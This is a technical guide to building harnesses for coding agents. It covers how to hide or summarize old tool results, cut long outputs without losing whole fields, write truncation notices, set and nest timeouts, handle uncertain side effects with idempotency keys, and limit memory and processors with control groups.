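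A harness can also limit how long a tool result stays in the context. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this with SWE-agent on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The simple method, observation masking, replaced every tool result more than ten turns old with a short placeholder and kept the model's reasoning and tool calls. The other method had a model summarize 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten intact. The comparison covered five model configurations, with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"). Each cell below gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

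| Model | Full history | Old results hidden | Old turns summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

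Hiding old results roughly halved the cost in four of the five configurations. It was also cheaper than summarizing in four, and in most cases the success rates were too close to tell apart. The paper's main conclusion leaves out the exception in the last row. With thinking turned on, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved significantly fewer problems under either method, and summaries reduced the number solved by more than twice as much as placeholders did.

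Summaries cost more partly because the summarizing calls made up as much as 7.2% of the bill. They also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with placeholders. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Qwen3-32B without thinking was an exception, with longer runs when the harness used placeholders.

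They then combined the methods, hiding old results from the start and summarizing only after many more turns had accumulated. On 50 problems with Qwen3-Coder, the combination cost 7% less than hiding alone and 11% less than summaries alone. The success rate rose by 2.6 percentage points, or about one more problem solved. The combination raised costs when they kept the original schedule of summarizing 21 turns at a time.

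The right number of turns to keep depends on the harness, so a value copied from another one could be far off. Ten worked best in SWE-agent, but it sharply reduced the success rate in OpenHands, where Lindenbauer and colleagues had to keep 58 to do as well as with summaries. They suggest that OpenHands needs more because it leaves failed attempts in the history, whereas SWE-agent removes retries caused by syntax errors. The search agents that Xia and colleagues tested did well with only the latest three turns.

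An output cap is still needed when old results are hidden, because the model reads each result in full when it arrives. Hiding can also make a large result more expensive, since a rolling window changes an earlier part of the prompt at every turn, which invalidates the prefix cache from that point on. If the 512 KiB log stays visible for ten turns and the model reads it at full price each time, it costs $3.93 at the example prices, about twice as much as leaving it in the history for all 41 turns with an ideal cache. Lindenbauer and colleagues measured their savings on ordinary runs, in which few results are nearly that large. A harness can reduce the extra cost by hiding old results in batches, for example every 20 turns, so that the earlier part of the prompt stays unchanged in between.

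## When a cut removes what the agent needed

A harness can keep every tool result under its output cap and still discard the one record the agent needed. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) measured this loss in their own agent, which reads Linux kernel traces, the records of programs' requests to the operating system. They introduced a fault into one container (a packaged program that runs in isolation from the others), and the agent had to identify which one.

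In 720 runs, the agent's tools returned 11,189 results. The harness cut 3,827 of them, about a third, and every cut result became invalid JSON. The cap was 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,500 tokens, although the largest prompt in any run used only 5.75% of the model's 400,000-token context window.

### Why position decides what survives

The harness kept the first 6,000 characters of each long result and discarded the rest. The effect is easier to see on a smaller scale. The following made-up result has 155 characters. It lists the processes that started during a recording, then those that were already running:

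```
{"started":[{"pid":812,"name":"backup"},{"pid":815,"name":"gzip"},{"pid":816,"name":"tar"}],"running":[{"pid":97,"name":"java"},{"pid":98,"name":"nginx"}]}
```

Under a cap of 80 characters, the model receives this:

```
{"started":[{"pid":812,"name":"backup"},{"pid":815,"name":"gzip"},{"pid":816,"na
```

Most of the first list survives, but nothing indicates that a second list ever existed. If the tool wrote `running` first, the same cut would keep both running processes and lose all the started ones. A harness that removes whole records can keep part of each list in 78 characters, and the result still parses:

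```
{"started":[{"pid":812,"name":"backup"}],"running":[{"pid":97,"name":"java"}]}
```

The tools in the study always wrote their fields in the same order, so the harness kept deleting the same fields. Within the cut results, one list of containers reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls, while another list in the same results reached it in 99.3%.

The agent's accuracy followed the same split. Faults that started a new process appeared in the early list, and the agent scored between 40 and 55 out of 60 on them. Faults in containers that were already running appeared only in the late list, and its scores on those ranged from 0 to 24. Sehgal and colleagues had previously attributed this gap to the limits of kernel traces. The match does not prove that the cut caused the gap. Comparing scores before and after the repair could not establish the cause either, because the researchers added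 two new analysis tools at the same time.

A test of the mechanism without a model applied both kinds of cut to 864 recorded results from 31 runs. The fixed-length cut broke every result over the cap, while the cut by whole records broke none. Results from tools that list things broke most often, with half of the process listings broken compared with 1% of the small summaries. Only 2.5% of all calls in this sample were affected, a far smaller share than in the 720 runs. At that rate, an engineer who inspected 20 calls at random would have a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

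The loss was much worse in a recording from a real deployment of 21 containers. The agent had to identify which service was running under a processor limit. The listing was 33,370 characters long, more than five times the cap. The harness would have delivered 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list, which held the evidence about the slow service.

The pipeline in the paper's title has five points where a harness can lose information, and the output cap is the first. The agent split its work among subtasks, each with its own turn limit. In a separate set of 554 subtasks, 51% stopped at exactly that limit. Another 98 passed nothing to the step that writes the final verdict. That step treated the missing output as if those subtasks had found nothing.

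### Extra work before wrong answers

Sehgal and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment in which they put the defects back into a repaired harness one at a time. The model, tools and task stayed the same, and they wrote down their predictions beforehand. Each main configuration had 15 runs, from five recordings with three repeats each. The table gives medians for faults that started a new process:

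| Harness | Correct | Tool calls | Broken results | Computations | Yield | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 0 | 18 | 0.61 | 567,000 |
| Fixed-length cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 27 | 32 | 0.34 | 5% more |
| Fixed-length cut, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 30 | 36 | 0.31 | 14% more |
| Fields reversed, no cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 0 | 16 | 0.61 | 12% fewer |

Yield is the number of findings the agent recorded divided by the number of computations it ran. The agent recorded a median of 11 findings in every configuration, so yield fell only because it ran more computations. With the cut in place, 40% of its calls returned broken results. It made 28% more calls than with the repaired harness, and 43% more when the fields were also in reverse order. Token use rose less, presumably because a cut result is shorter. Reversing the fields without cutting anything left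 the yield at 0.61 (last row), so their order did not cause the drop in yield.

With the fields reversed, the agent named the process at fault in all 15 runs, although the researchers had expected it to miss the process. The reversal moved the process into the part that the harness deleted, so it disappeared from every listing. But it was the busiest process in the recording, with 14.0% of all kernel events, so it came near the top of every sorted table the agent made, and a fixed-length cut keeps the top of a table.

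They concluded from this that a cut leads to wrong answers only when the agent has no other way to get the information. Until then, it makes extra work for the agent. In the deployment recording, the agent had no other way to find the slow service, because it was one of five Java containers that each produced about 1.4% of the events, and no sorted table would single it out.

They tested this case by running the agent on the deployment recording. It named the right service in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and in 0 of 5 with the fixed-length cut. These numbers are too small to rely on. If the cut made no difference, chance alone would put all three successes in the repaired group about 12% of the time. The three failures with the repaired harness had causes unrelated to missing data.

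The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a fixed-length cut deletes whole categories of data, and reasonable evidence that the agent then does more work. It does not prove that the cut caused the accuracy gap in the 720 runs, and Sehgal and colleagues list an experiment to test that as future work. They studied one harness, one model and one kind of task, and repeated runs of five recordings do not provide 15 independent faults. They also had to lower the cap in the controlled experiment because those recordings were smaller.

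Anyone who repeats the test could get misleading scores by counting any mention of the guilty process as a correct answer. The first version of the scoring did this, and one configuration scored 14 of 15. The final version counted only the name in the answer field, and the same configuration scored 2 of 15.

### How other frameworks cut

Sehgal and colleagues also read the code that handles tool output in current releases of seven agent frameworks. Two of them cut results by position. The langchain-core library keeps only the first 500 characters of a serialized result, a twentieth of the smallest default cap in the earlier table. The smolagents library removes the middle of any result over 20,000 characters, which can delete whole fields from JSON.

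Three of the frameworks do not cut tool output, so a long result goes into the context window in full. Another cuts only the copy it stores for tracing. The last has a component for shell commands that removes whole lines and reports the cut to the model, as the researchers recommend. The sample is a little smaller than it looks, because it includes two LangChain packages and two AutoGen packages.

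### What agents do after a cut

Invalid JSON at least gives the model a sign that something is missing. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incomplete results, in which the damage is often visible, from inconsistent ones, which look normal but conflict with other information. If a harness removes whole records to keep the JSON valid, the incomplete result looks complete, and the loss can be harder to notice unless the harness reports it.

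In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into the tools of six models on 24 multi-step tasks. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a well-formed but wrong value, such as a changed number or a list with an item missing, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the tool call succeeded, so the real detection rate for wrong values is below 58.8%. Kraishan then added a prompt line asking the agent to check every result. On the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 tested, this changed detection by 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points, neither of which is distinguishable from zero. A general instruction to be careful is thus a poor substitute for a notice from the harness, which can specify exactly what was removed.

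In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey studied what agents do after such a notice. Their sample of 600 runs contains 518 truncation notices in 56,164 tool results. The harness added advice to 468 of the notices, for example to narrow the search with `grep -n`, while the other 50 only marked the cut. Agents narrowed the query in their next action after 76.9% of the notices with advice and 44.0% of those without. No agent repeated the identical command, and only one ended its run immediately after a notice with advice.

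Kumar and Pandey did not assign the notices at random, so the commands that led to a bare notice may have differed from the rest. With only 50 bare notices, sampling error alone makes the 44.0% uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The runs also don't show whether the agents recovered the right text.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) reports similar evidence from a controlled experiment on faulty tool results. The researchers built a program that checks results for impossible or contradictory values and appends a warning that lists other tools the agent could try. Without the list, the warning did no better than no warning. Restoring the list raised the share of completed tasks by 11.4 percentage points. Adding more detail about what was wrong had no detectable effect, although the test could have missed a gain of less than about 18 points. The finding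 applies to cut results only by analogy, but it suggests that the most valuable part of a notice is the next step it names.

Agents do not always retrieve the full text when they can. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced old tool results with short placeholders and gave agents a tool to retrieve the originals. In 36 of 64 settings, no agent called the tool, and success rates were on average no better than without it. The 76.9% in *TurnCost* seems to conflict with this, but it comes from runs in which agents had just asked for something and received only part of it. The results that Fan and colleagues removed were old, and the agents had already had a chance to use them.

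When an agent does look further, it may read the wrong file. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required a chemistry simulator. The harness saved the simulator's long report to a file and returned an index of its sections. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs. In those runs, they usually answered from a second file that they had asked the simulator to write, which gave the same values with more digits. They often cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, and picked the wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in about a tenth of its runs.

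To isolate the effect of the file, Zhang and colleagues continued identical simulations in two ways. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% of questions correctly with the report in its context and 61.8% with it in a file. Telling the models to round correctly did not help. Telling them to answer from the report almost eliminated the skipping, and they then answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the correct value.

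### Writing the notice

A notice should state the original size, what the harness kept, and how to get the rest. For the 512 KiB log in the earlier examples, cut to 30,000 characters, it could look like this:

```
OUTPUT CUT: pytest printed 524,288 characters (6,554 lines).
Shown below: the first 5,000 and the last 25,000 characters.
Complete output: /tmp/agent/pytest-14.log
Use that file, not this excerpt, for counts and for the cause of a failure.
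Find failures:  grep -n "FAILED" /tmp/agent/pytest-14.log | head -50
Read a section: sed -n '2000,2100p' /tmp/agent/pytest-14.log
```

This takes about a hundred tokens. The model can judge from the sizes how much it is missing, which it couldn't do from the word "truncated" alone. The fourth line applies the lesson from Zhang and colleagues by naming the file to trust. The model can copy the two commands for its next step, and both limit their own output, so the search is unlikely to trigger another cut.

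For a structured result, the notice should give a separate record count for each field, for example "30 of 118 started processes and 30 of 128 running processes." A single total would hide the loss of an entire list. If the tool accepts a filter or a page number, the notice can name that argument.

The commands in the sample read a saved copy of the output, so the agent does not have to run the tests again. Avoiding a rerun matters more when a command changes something, because an agent that reruns a database migration to see the rest of its output also repeats the migration. If the harness keeps no copy, the notice should include that fact and suggest a read-only query.

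The truncation notice belongs at the top of the result, because a second cap elsewhere in the software may cut off the end. The developer should also check that the notice appears in the final request to the model, since the agent can't see a notice that appears only in the user's terminal.

### Signs of harmful cuts in a log

An ordinary run log may contain only the text that the model received, in which case it cannot reveal what the harness removed. An audit needs the full result as well, or at least its size and the number of records in each field. With both versions, the following signs are fairly easy to find:

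| Sign | How to check | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable results | Run a JSON parser on the delivered text of every tool that returns JSON | The tool itself printed invalid JSON |
| A field that rarely arrives | Compare the fields in the full and delivered versions | The field is usually empty |
| Repeated queries | Look for three or more calls in a row to the same tool, with the same or different arguments | The agent is narrowing its search, as the notice advised |
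| More work for the same findings | Compare calls and computations per finding before and after a change to the cap | The later tasks were harder |
| A confident answer from partial data | Check whether the harness cut the results behind the answer, and whether the agent read the rest | The visible part contained the answer |

A search for exact repeats would miss most of the repeated calls. After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but they did so with identical arguments in fewer than 2% of trials. Some of those calls were probably sensible retries, so repeated calls are most useful as a sign of trouble when they appear together with a cut result.

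Confident answers from partial data are the hardest to spot because nothing fails. *Silent Tool Truncation*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a typical case in which the log records a successful tool call, the model gives an answer that looks complete, and the error is discovered weeks later when a customer complains. An ordinary program would usually crash on half a JSON document, but a model can answer from the half it has. To find these cases, an auditor can work back from the final answer to the last file or result the agent read. If that was an excerpt and the agent never opened the full version, the answer needs checking even if it sounds right.

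Improvements elsewhere can hide the problem. Sehgal and colleagues found that their agent reached the same verdict with a written procedure as with free exploration, using 35% of the tokens. Such a procedure can reduce the agent's need for the data that the harness deletes, so a team may think it has fixed the agent even though the harness is still deleting that data.

Developers can catch much of this before release, mostly without running a model. An automated test can pass the harness a result several times longer than the cap, with a recognizable record at the end of each field. It can then check that the delivered text parses, that every field is either present or listed in the notice, and that the suggested commands retrieve the missing records. A second test should give the model a question whose answer lies beyond the cut.

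## Setting execution timeouts

To choose a timeout, a developer needs to know how long the action normally takes and how often it hangs. The harness also needs a procedure for handling timeouts, because the action may be half finished when time runs out.

### The clocks in a run and how they nest

An agent run has at least four timers. The innermost covers a single command, such as `pytest`. The second covers the tool call that contains it, including preparing the command and returning its output. The third covers each request to the model, since a model's reply can stall too. The outermost covers the whole run.

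Some timeouts count from the start of an action and others from the last sign of progress. By default, Codex stops waiting for a model's reply after five minutes without new data, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. An idle timeout like this suits replies, which arrive a few words at a time. It works less well for commands, because a compiler can run silently for ten minutes and a hung program can keep redrawing its progress bar.

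OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run Codex inside its own harness, has moved away from idle timeouts for whole turns. Its *Codex timeouts and turn settlement* lists three idle limits the project has retired. OpenClaw now waits for an explicit message that the turn has ended. It gives each attempt 48 hours by default, and progress does not extend that limit.

An outer timeout should be longer than the one inside it, so that the inner one expires first and the model receives an error it can respond to. OpenClaw adds 30 seconds for each layer. If the model gives a tool 300 seconds, the timeout around the tool call expires at 330 seconds and the timeout on Codex's request for that call expires at 360.

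It is easy to break this order by changing one setting. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service that runs coding agents as jobs on GitHub, gives each job 20 minutes by default, according to GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration*. Suppose a developer raises the limit for one tool call to 30 minutes and leaves the job's limit alone. A 25-minute test suite still cannot finish. The job ends while the tests are running, and the agent has no turn left in which to report what it found. A ten-minute command that starts 15 minutes into the job has the same problem, even though its own limit is below the job's. The harness can prevent both by calculating the limit for each call when the call starts:

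```
limit = min( requested limit, cap for this tool, time left in the run − reserve )
```

The reserve is the time the model needs to write up its work, perhaps two minutes. If the harness also gives the model the resulting limit, the model can choose to run one test file instead of the whole suite.

Retries can extend the total wait beyond a single inner timeout. Codex retries an interrupted reply up to five times by default. If it treats a stall as an interruption, it could wait 30 minutes for data across the first attempt and five retries, which is longer than GitHub's default job timeout.

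A run can also stall while it waits for a person. In Claude Code, questions to the user stay open by default until someone answers, and permission prompts never close by themselves. In an unattended run, only an external timeout would end the wait. Anthropic has since added a setting that denies any call that would wait for permission, so the agent can continue with something else.

A tool may enforce a shorter timeout than the agent requested. ConnectOnion's *Ten minutes was not a timeout policy* (2026), a post by the developers of an agent library, describes a shell tool that silently reduced any requested limit above 600 seconds to 600. When an agent requested two hours for a command, the tool stopped it after ten minutes. ConnectOnion removed the cap, but the model could then request a week, which makes an outer limit more important. Keeping the cap would also have been reasonable if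 the tool had rejected larger values with an error.

Claude Code has a similar problem. Its maximum timeout is the larger of two variables, `BASH_MAX_TIMEOUT_MS` and `BASH_DEFAULT_TIMEOUT_MS`. An administrator who lowers the first to one minute but leaves the second at its two-minute default still gets a maximum of two minutes. Anthropic's *Environment variables* also warns that older versions could misread numbers in scientific notation, so a timeout written as `1e6` milliseconds, about 17 minutes, could become one millisecond.

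### Stopping a command and reporting it

When a command's time runs out, the harness should first ask it to stop, which gives the program a chance to finish writing a file or release a lock. If the program is still running after a short grace period, the harness kills it. On Linux, a harness written in Python could do this as follows:

```
p = subprocess.Popen(command, shell=True, start_new_session=True,
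                     stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL, stdout=log, stderr=log)
try:
    p.wait(timeout=120)
except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    os.killpg(p.pid, signal.SIGTERM)   # ask every process in the group to stop
    time.sleep(10)                     # grace period
    os.killpg(p.pid, signal.SIGKILL)   # kill whatever is left
    p.wait()
```

The command writes to a log file, so its partial output survives. Its input is empty, so a program that tries to read an answer reaches the end of the input immediately instead of waiting.

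The code signals a whole group of processes because one command often starts several. A shell may start a test runner, which starts a web server and a database. If the harness kills only the shell, the other processes keep running as orphans. They can hold memory, occupy a network port or continue writing to the project's files. The next test run may fail because the port is in use, and the agent may look for a bug in the project's code. Python's simpler `subprocess.run` has this weakness because at a timeout it kills only the process it started directly.

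A process can still escape by moving to its own group. OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool* explains that on Linux its harness takes over orphaned processes and stops them even if they have changed groups. On macOS the harness relies on the group, so a detached tmux server, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, can outlive the cleanup. OpenClaw then adds a note that a process may still be running. A container, where available, is simpler because stopping it stops everything inside.

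Cleanup takes time, so a harness can return the timeout result before the processes have ended. OpenClaw therefore separates a request to stop a process from confirmation that it has stopped. When the model kills an active background process, the first reply can confirm the request but mark the termination as unconfirmed. The model then has to check again before it starts anything that needs the same port or files.

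After a timeout, the tool needs to report to the model that the command did not finish, what it had printed so far, and whether it is still running. ConnectOnion's old tool also got this wrong. It returned the timeout as ordinary text beginning with "Error:", so the harness recorded the call as a success and the agent continued as if the command had completed. The tool now raises an exception, which the harness records as a `TimeoutExpired` error. The model still gets a readable message, and other programs can detect the timeout from the error type instead of the wording.

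The reported cause of a stop matters too. Artemonim wrote in a forum thread, *Agent was interrupted after working in the console for a long time*, that a December 2025 version of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported commands that ran for more than ten minutes as "User aborted request." A model that receives this message could reasonably conclude that the user wants it to stop. A member of Cursor's staff replied that a fix to distinguish timeouts from user cancellations was coming.

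### When nobody knows whether the action took effect

A timeout shows only that no answer arrived in time. Suppose an agent calls a tool that refunds $40 to a customer, and the call times out after 60 seconds. The request may have been lost, the payment service may still be processing it, or the service may have paid the refund after 59 seconds and replied too late. The harness gets the same timeout error in all three cases. A retry is harmless if the request was lost, but it pays the customer twice if the refund already went through.

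Killing the local process may not stop the work, because a server that has already received the request can keep processing it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, for example, neither a timeout nor a lost connection to Codex proves that the work has stopped.

An idempotent action is safe to repeat because it leaves the same result whether it runs once or several times. Setting an order's status to "shipped" is idempotent, while adding $40 to a balance is not. A service can make non-idempotent actions safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the client sends with the request. The service stores the outcome with the key. If it receives the same key again, it returns the stored outcome instead of repeating the action.

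The key has to stay the same across attempts, which is harder to ensure with an agent than with an ordinary program. When a call times out, the model may write a new tool call for the same refund. If the harness generates a new key for every call, the service treats the two calls as separate refunds. The harness can avoid this by building the key from the intended action, for example from the order number and the line item being refunded.

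If the service does not accept keys, the agent should check the current state first, for example by listing the refunds on that order. The first request may still be in progress at that point, so it helps to wait and check again. For a large payment, it is safer to hand the decision to a person. The same precaution applies to a database migration or a deployment script that the harness killed partway through.

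OpenClaw has several of these precautions built in. When a background command times out, OpenClaw advises the model to "verify any external side effects before retrying." If certain connections to Codex fail, it may retry the turn once, but only if the turn is safe to repeat. Evidence that the agent had already replied, called a tool or changed something can make a retry unsafe. In that case, OpenClaw reports the failure and leaves the retry to someone who has checked what the agent did.

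Repeating a read is normally safe, although many retries at once can overload a slow service. When an OpenClaw request for its list of sessions times out, a later identical request can join the pending one instead of starting another. After two failures in a row, OpenClaw waits five seconds before the next attempt and then doubles the delay each time, up to a minute.

### Choosing the length

The expected waste per call combines the time lost on hung commands with the time lost on slow ones:

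```
waste = h × T + s × (T + m)
```

T is the time limit, h is the share of calls that hang, and s is the share that would finish only after T. Hung calls and slow calls each waste T, since the harness discards a slow call's work when it stops the call. After a slow call, the model also needs another turn of m seconds to request a longer limit.

Suppose a model turn takes 20 seconds, 4% of calls need five minutes, 1% hang, and the rest finish within a minute. With a limit of 120 seconds, the waste is 0.01 × 120 + 0.04 × 140, or 6.8 seconds per call. With a limit of 600 seconds no call is too slow, so the waste is 0.01 × 600, or 6.0 seconds. If 3% of calls hang, the same limits waste 9.2 and 18 seconds. The table adds two limits that sit just above the times the commands need:

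| Limit | Waste per call if 1% hang | Waste per call if 3% hang |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 6.8 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| 310 seconds | 3.1 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| 600 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 18.0 seconds |

No command finishes between 60 and 300 seconds, so a 120-second limit lets no more commands finish than a 60-second limit and wastes more time on the calls it stops. The limits worth considering are therefore just above a cluster of command durations. In this example, a limit of 310 seconds is best if 1% of calls hang, and 60 seconds is best if 3% do. The two limits waste the same amount of time when about 1.3% of calls hang.

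The formula makes several assumptions:

- The model recognizes that a slow command needs more time and requests enough on the second attempt. If it repeats the command under the same limit, each repeat wastes another T + m.
- The harness discards all the work of a killed command. Many build tools keep the files they have already compiled, so the real loss is often smaller.
- The agent does not retry hung commands.
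- The only cost is time. A killed migration can do damage that no number of seconds represents.

To estimate h and s, the harness should log how long each command takes during a period with a very generous limit. Under a tight limit, slow commands and hung ones both end at the limit, so the log doesn't show which were which. The same method works for memory.

A single time limit rarely suits every command, since `ls` should finish in a second and a build may need twenty minutes. Letting the model request a longer limit, as Claude Code does, works when the model can predict that a command will be slow. For commands known to be slow, such as the project's test suite, the developer can include the usual duration in the standing instructions.

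Reducing h is often better than adjusting T. One avoidable cause of hangs is a command that asks for a password. According to Docker's *Shell Tool*, a `sudo` command that needs a password hangs in Docker's agent software until it times out. An optional setting passes the request to the user, who must answer before the command times out. OpenClaw flags a background command as probably waiting for input if it can still receive input but has been silent for 15 seconds. The model can then respond without waiting for the timeout.

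### Killing a command or moving it to the background

When a command reaches the timeout, a harness can move it to the background, as Claude Code usually does, instead of killing it. The model gets an identifier for checking on the command. A slow command then keeps its work, and only the extra turn is wasted. In the example with 1% of calls hanging and a 120-second limit, the waste falls from 6.8 seconds per call to 1.2 + 0.04 × 20, or 2.0 seconds. This assumes the model can tell at that point which commands have hung and has other work to do while the slow ones finish. If it can only wait for the tests, moving a hung command to the background saves no time.

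A harness that lets a command keep running after returning control to the model needs separate limits on how long the model waits and how long the command can run. OpenClaw returns control to the model after ten seconds by default but lets the command run for up to 30 minutes before killing it.

When Claude Code moves a command to the background, the result begins "Command did not complete within its 120s timeout" and includes the path of the output file. Anthropic lists three kinds of command that Claude Code kills at the timeout instead: commands that start with `sleep`, commands that run `git` anywhere, and compound commands that it cannot fully parse. The `git` rule presumably prevents a background command from changing the repository while the agent works on it. The parsing rule is easier to trigger by accident. A long build normally survives the timeout, but Claude Code kills it if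 the model ends the command with `exit "${PIPESTATUS[0]}"`, a common way to preserve an exit code. An auditor who runs `sleep 300`, the obvious test of a two-minute timeout, could wrongly conclude that Claude Code kills every slow command.

Background commands also stop when whatever owns them ends. In Claude Code's non-interactive mode, they stop shortly after the run's final result, so an agent that gives its final answer while a build is still running in the background loses the build.

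The model also has to detect when a command has ended. If it does this by checking repeatedly, each check is a turn that re-reads the history. With 100,000 tokens of history and the cached price from the earlier examples, a check costs at least $0.03. A check in OpenClaw waits at most 30 seconds, so watching a silent 20-minute build takes 40 checks and costs $1.20. Codex allows up to five minutes per check, so the same build takes four checks and costs $0.12. But if the provider deletes the cached history between those four checks, they also cost $1.20.

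A message from the harness when the command finishes is cheaper and faster than having the agent check for itself. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* offers this as an option, off by default, and recommends it for builds and tests but not for servers, which are supposed to keep running. OpenClaw sends such messages by default, but outside chat channels it skips commands that succeed without printing anything. A quiet build could therefore finish without the model being notified, so the agent still has to check.

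Users have reported agents that never detect that a command has finished. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes background commands whose output and shell prompt were visible in the terminal while the status tool still returned "RUNNING" with no output. The agent kept checking for five to ten minutes or more, several times a session, until the user cancelled and pasted in the result. The tool listed some finished commands as having run for more than six hours.

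In the Cursor thread, another user had forbidden background commands because the agent checked on them at random, used up tokens and sometimes killed them for no apparent reason. The user later worked around this with a foreground loop that reads the end of the background command's output file every second and exits when an exit code appears. The model then spends one turn waiting, unless the loop reaches the foreground timeout.

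These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the failures are, and the companies may have fixed them since. Developers can test for the failures by having the harness run a command that outlasts the waiting limit and then exits, once with output and once without, and confirming that the model receives the result both times. A second limit, on the number of checks with unchanged output, would catch the remaining cases. OpenClaw counts such checks when detecting loops.

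When a command times out, killing it is better if it should have been quick or if it changes files the agent is about to edit. For builds, test suites and downloads, moving the command to the background saves more work, provided that completion messages reach the agent and a hard limit eventually ends the process.

### Defaults in current software

The defaults in official documentation range from 30 seconds to 30 minutes for a single action:

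| Software | One command or tool call | Other clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell commands | 2 minutes; the model can request up to 10 | Subagents: 10 minutes without progress |
| OpenAI Codex, MCP tools | 60 seconds | Starting an MCP server: 10 seconds. Model reply: 5 minutes without data |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | 60 seconds with Claude, 120 with Codex | Whole job: 20 minutes, and never more than 6 hours |
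| OpenClaw, shell commands | 30 minutes; returns control after 10 seconds | Whole attempt when running Codex: 48 hours |
| OpenClaw, its other tools when called by Codex | 90 seconds for most; usually 10 minutes at most | Same as above |
| Docker Agent, shell commands | 30 seconds | One wait for a background job: 60 seconds |

The GitHub figures date from April 2026 and the others from October. Codex has a separate limit of 30 minutes per worker for jobs that start one agent per spreadsheet row.

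The shortest defaults would stop many ordinary builds. For larger projects, with builds that take 10 to 30 minutes, GitHub recommends allowing 60 to 120 minutes for the job. That leaves time for about four to six builds, and an agent usually has to rebuild after each attempted fix. GitHub also suggests building the project in a separate step before the agent starts and saving the result, so that the agent can spend its time on analysis and edits. This helps most when the agent changes only a small part of the code.

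Even an agent with a default time limit on every command needs a time limit on the model, because the model can stall in the middle of a reply. According to Anthropic, subagents in Claude Code that stalled this way used to hang silently, but they now fail with an error after ten minutes.

### How time limits affect results

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that scores agents on command-line tasks, changed its time limit to eight hours for every task in version 4.0, released in August 2026. Terminal-Bench reports that frontier models rarely or never time out at this setting, and that the new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the model's maximum length.

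Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception and still ran out of time on some tasks. It used 21.6 billion tokens across all its runs, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and its running time varied widely. A limit that rarely affects one model can therefore affect another from the same company.

The announcement does not give scores under different time limits, so it is unclear how many more tasks agents solve with eight hours. The same release changed the processor and memory limits, removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others, any of which could have reduced the errors. When time limits change, Terminal-Bench requires every agent to run again before anyone compares scores.

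The eight hours cover a whole attempt, so they do not justify an eight-hour limit on a single command. They are also 24 times the 20-minute limit of GitHub's default job. A team that picks a model by its Terminal-Bench score and runs it in such a job would need to test it on a sample of the team's own tasks under the 20-minute limit.

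## Memory and processor limits, and how much headroom to leave

A command can finish well within its timeout and still use up all the memory on the machine. On Linux, the usual protection is a control group (cgroup), a kernel feature that limits the total resources a set of processes can use. Setting a limit takes one line, but choosing the number is harder because a coding agent uses little memory for most of a run and may then need twenty times as much for a second or two.

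### How control groups work

Control groups form a tree, and every process belongs to exactly one group, as Heo explains in *Control Group v2* (2015), the kernel's official documentation. A new process starts in the group of the process that launched it, so a limit on a test runner also covers any server or database that the tests start. A group lower in the tree can tighten the limits set above it but not loosen them.

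An administrator sets the limits by writing to files. These lines limit the commands of one agent:

```
cd /sys/fs/cgroup/agent7/tools
echo 3G > memory.high              # soft limit
echo 4G > memory.max               # hard limit
echo 1 > memory.oom.group          # kill the whole group or nothing
echo "200000 100000" > cpu.max     # microseconds of processor time per period
echo 500 > pids.max                # processes and threads
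```

When the group passes the soft limit of 3 GB, the kernel slows its processes and tries to reclaim memory, for example by dropping cached file data. It never kills a process for passing the soft limit. If the group reaches the hard limit of 4 GB and the kernel cannot reclaim enough memory, the kernel's out-of-memory (OOM) killer ends a process in the group. By default, it may kill only the database and leave the tests waiting for it. Enabling `memory.oom.group` makes the kernel kill everything in the group together.

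The `cpu.max` line allows 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds, which amounts to two processors. A group that uses up its share waits for the next period, so a processor limit slows a command without killing it, though the delay can push the command past its timeout. Tests that keep four processors busy for 90 seconds need three minutes on two processors, and a two-minute timeout would stop them.

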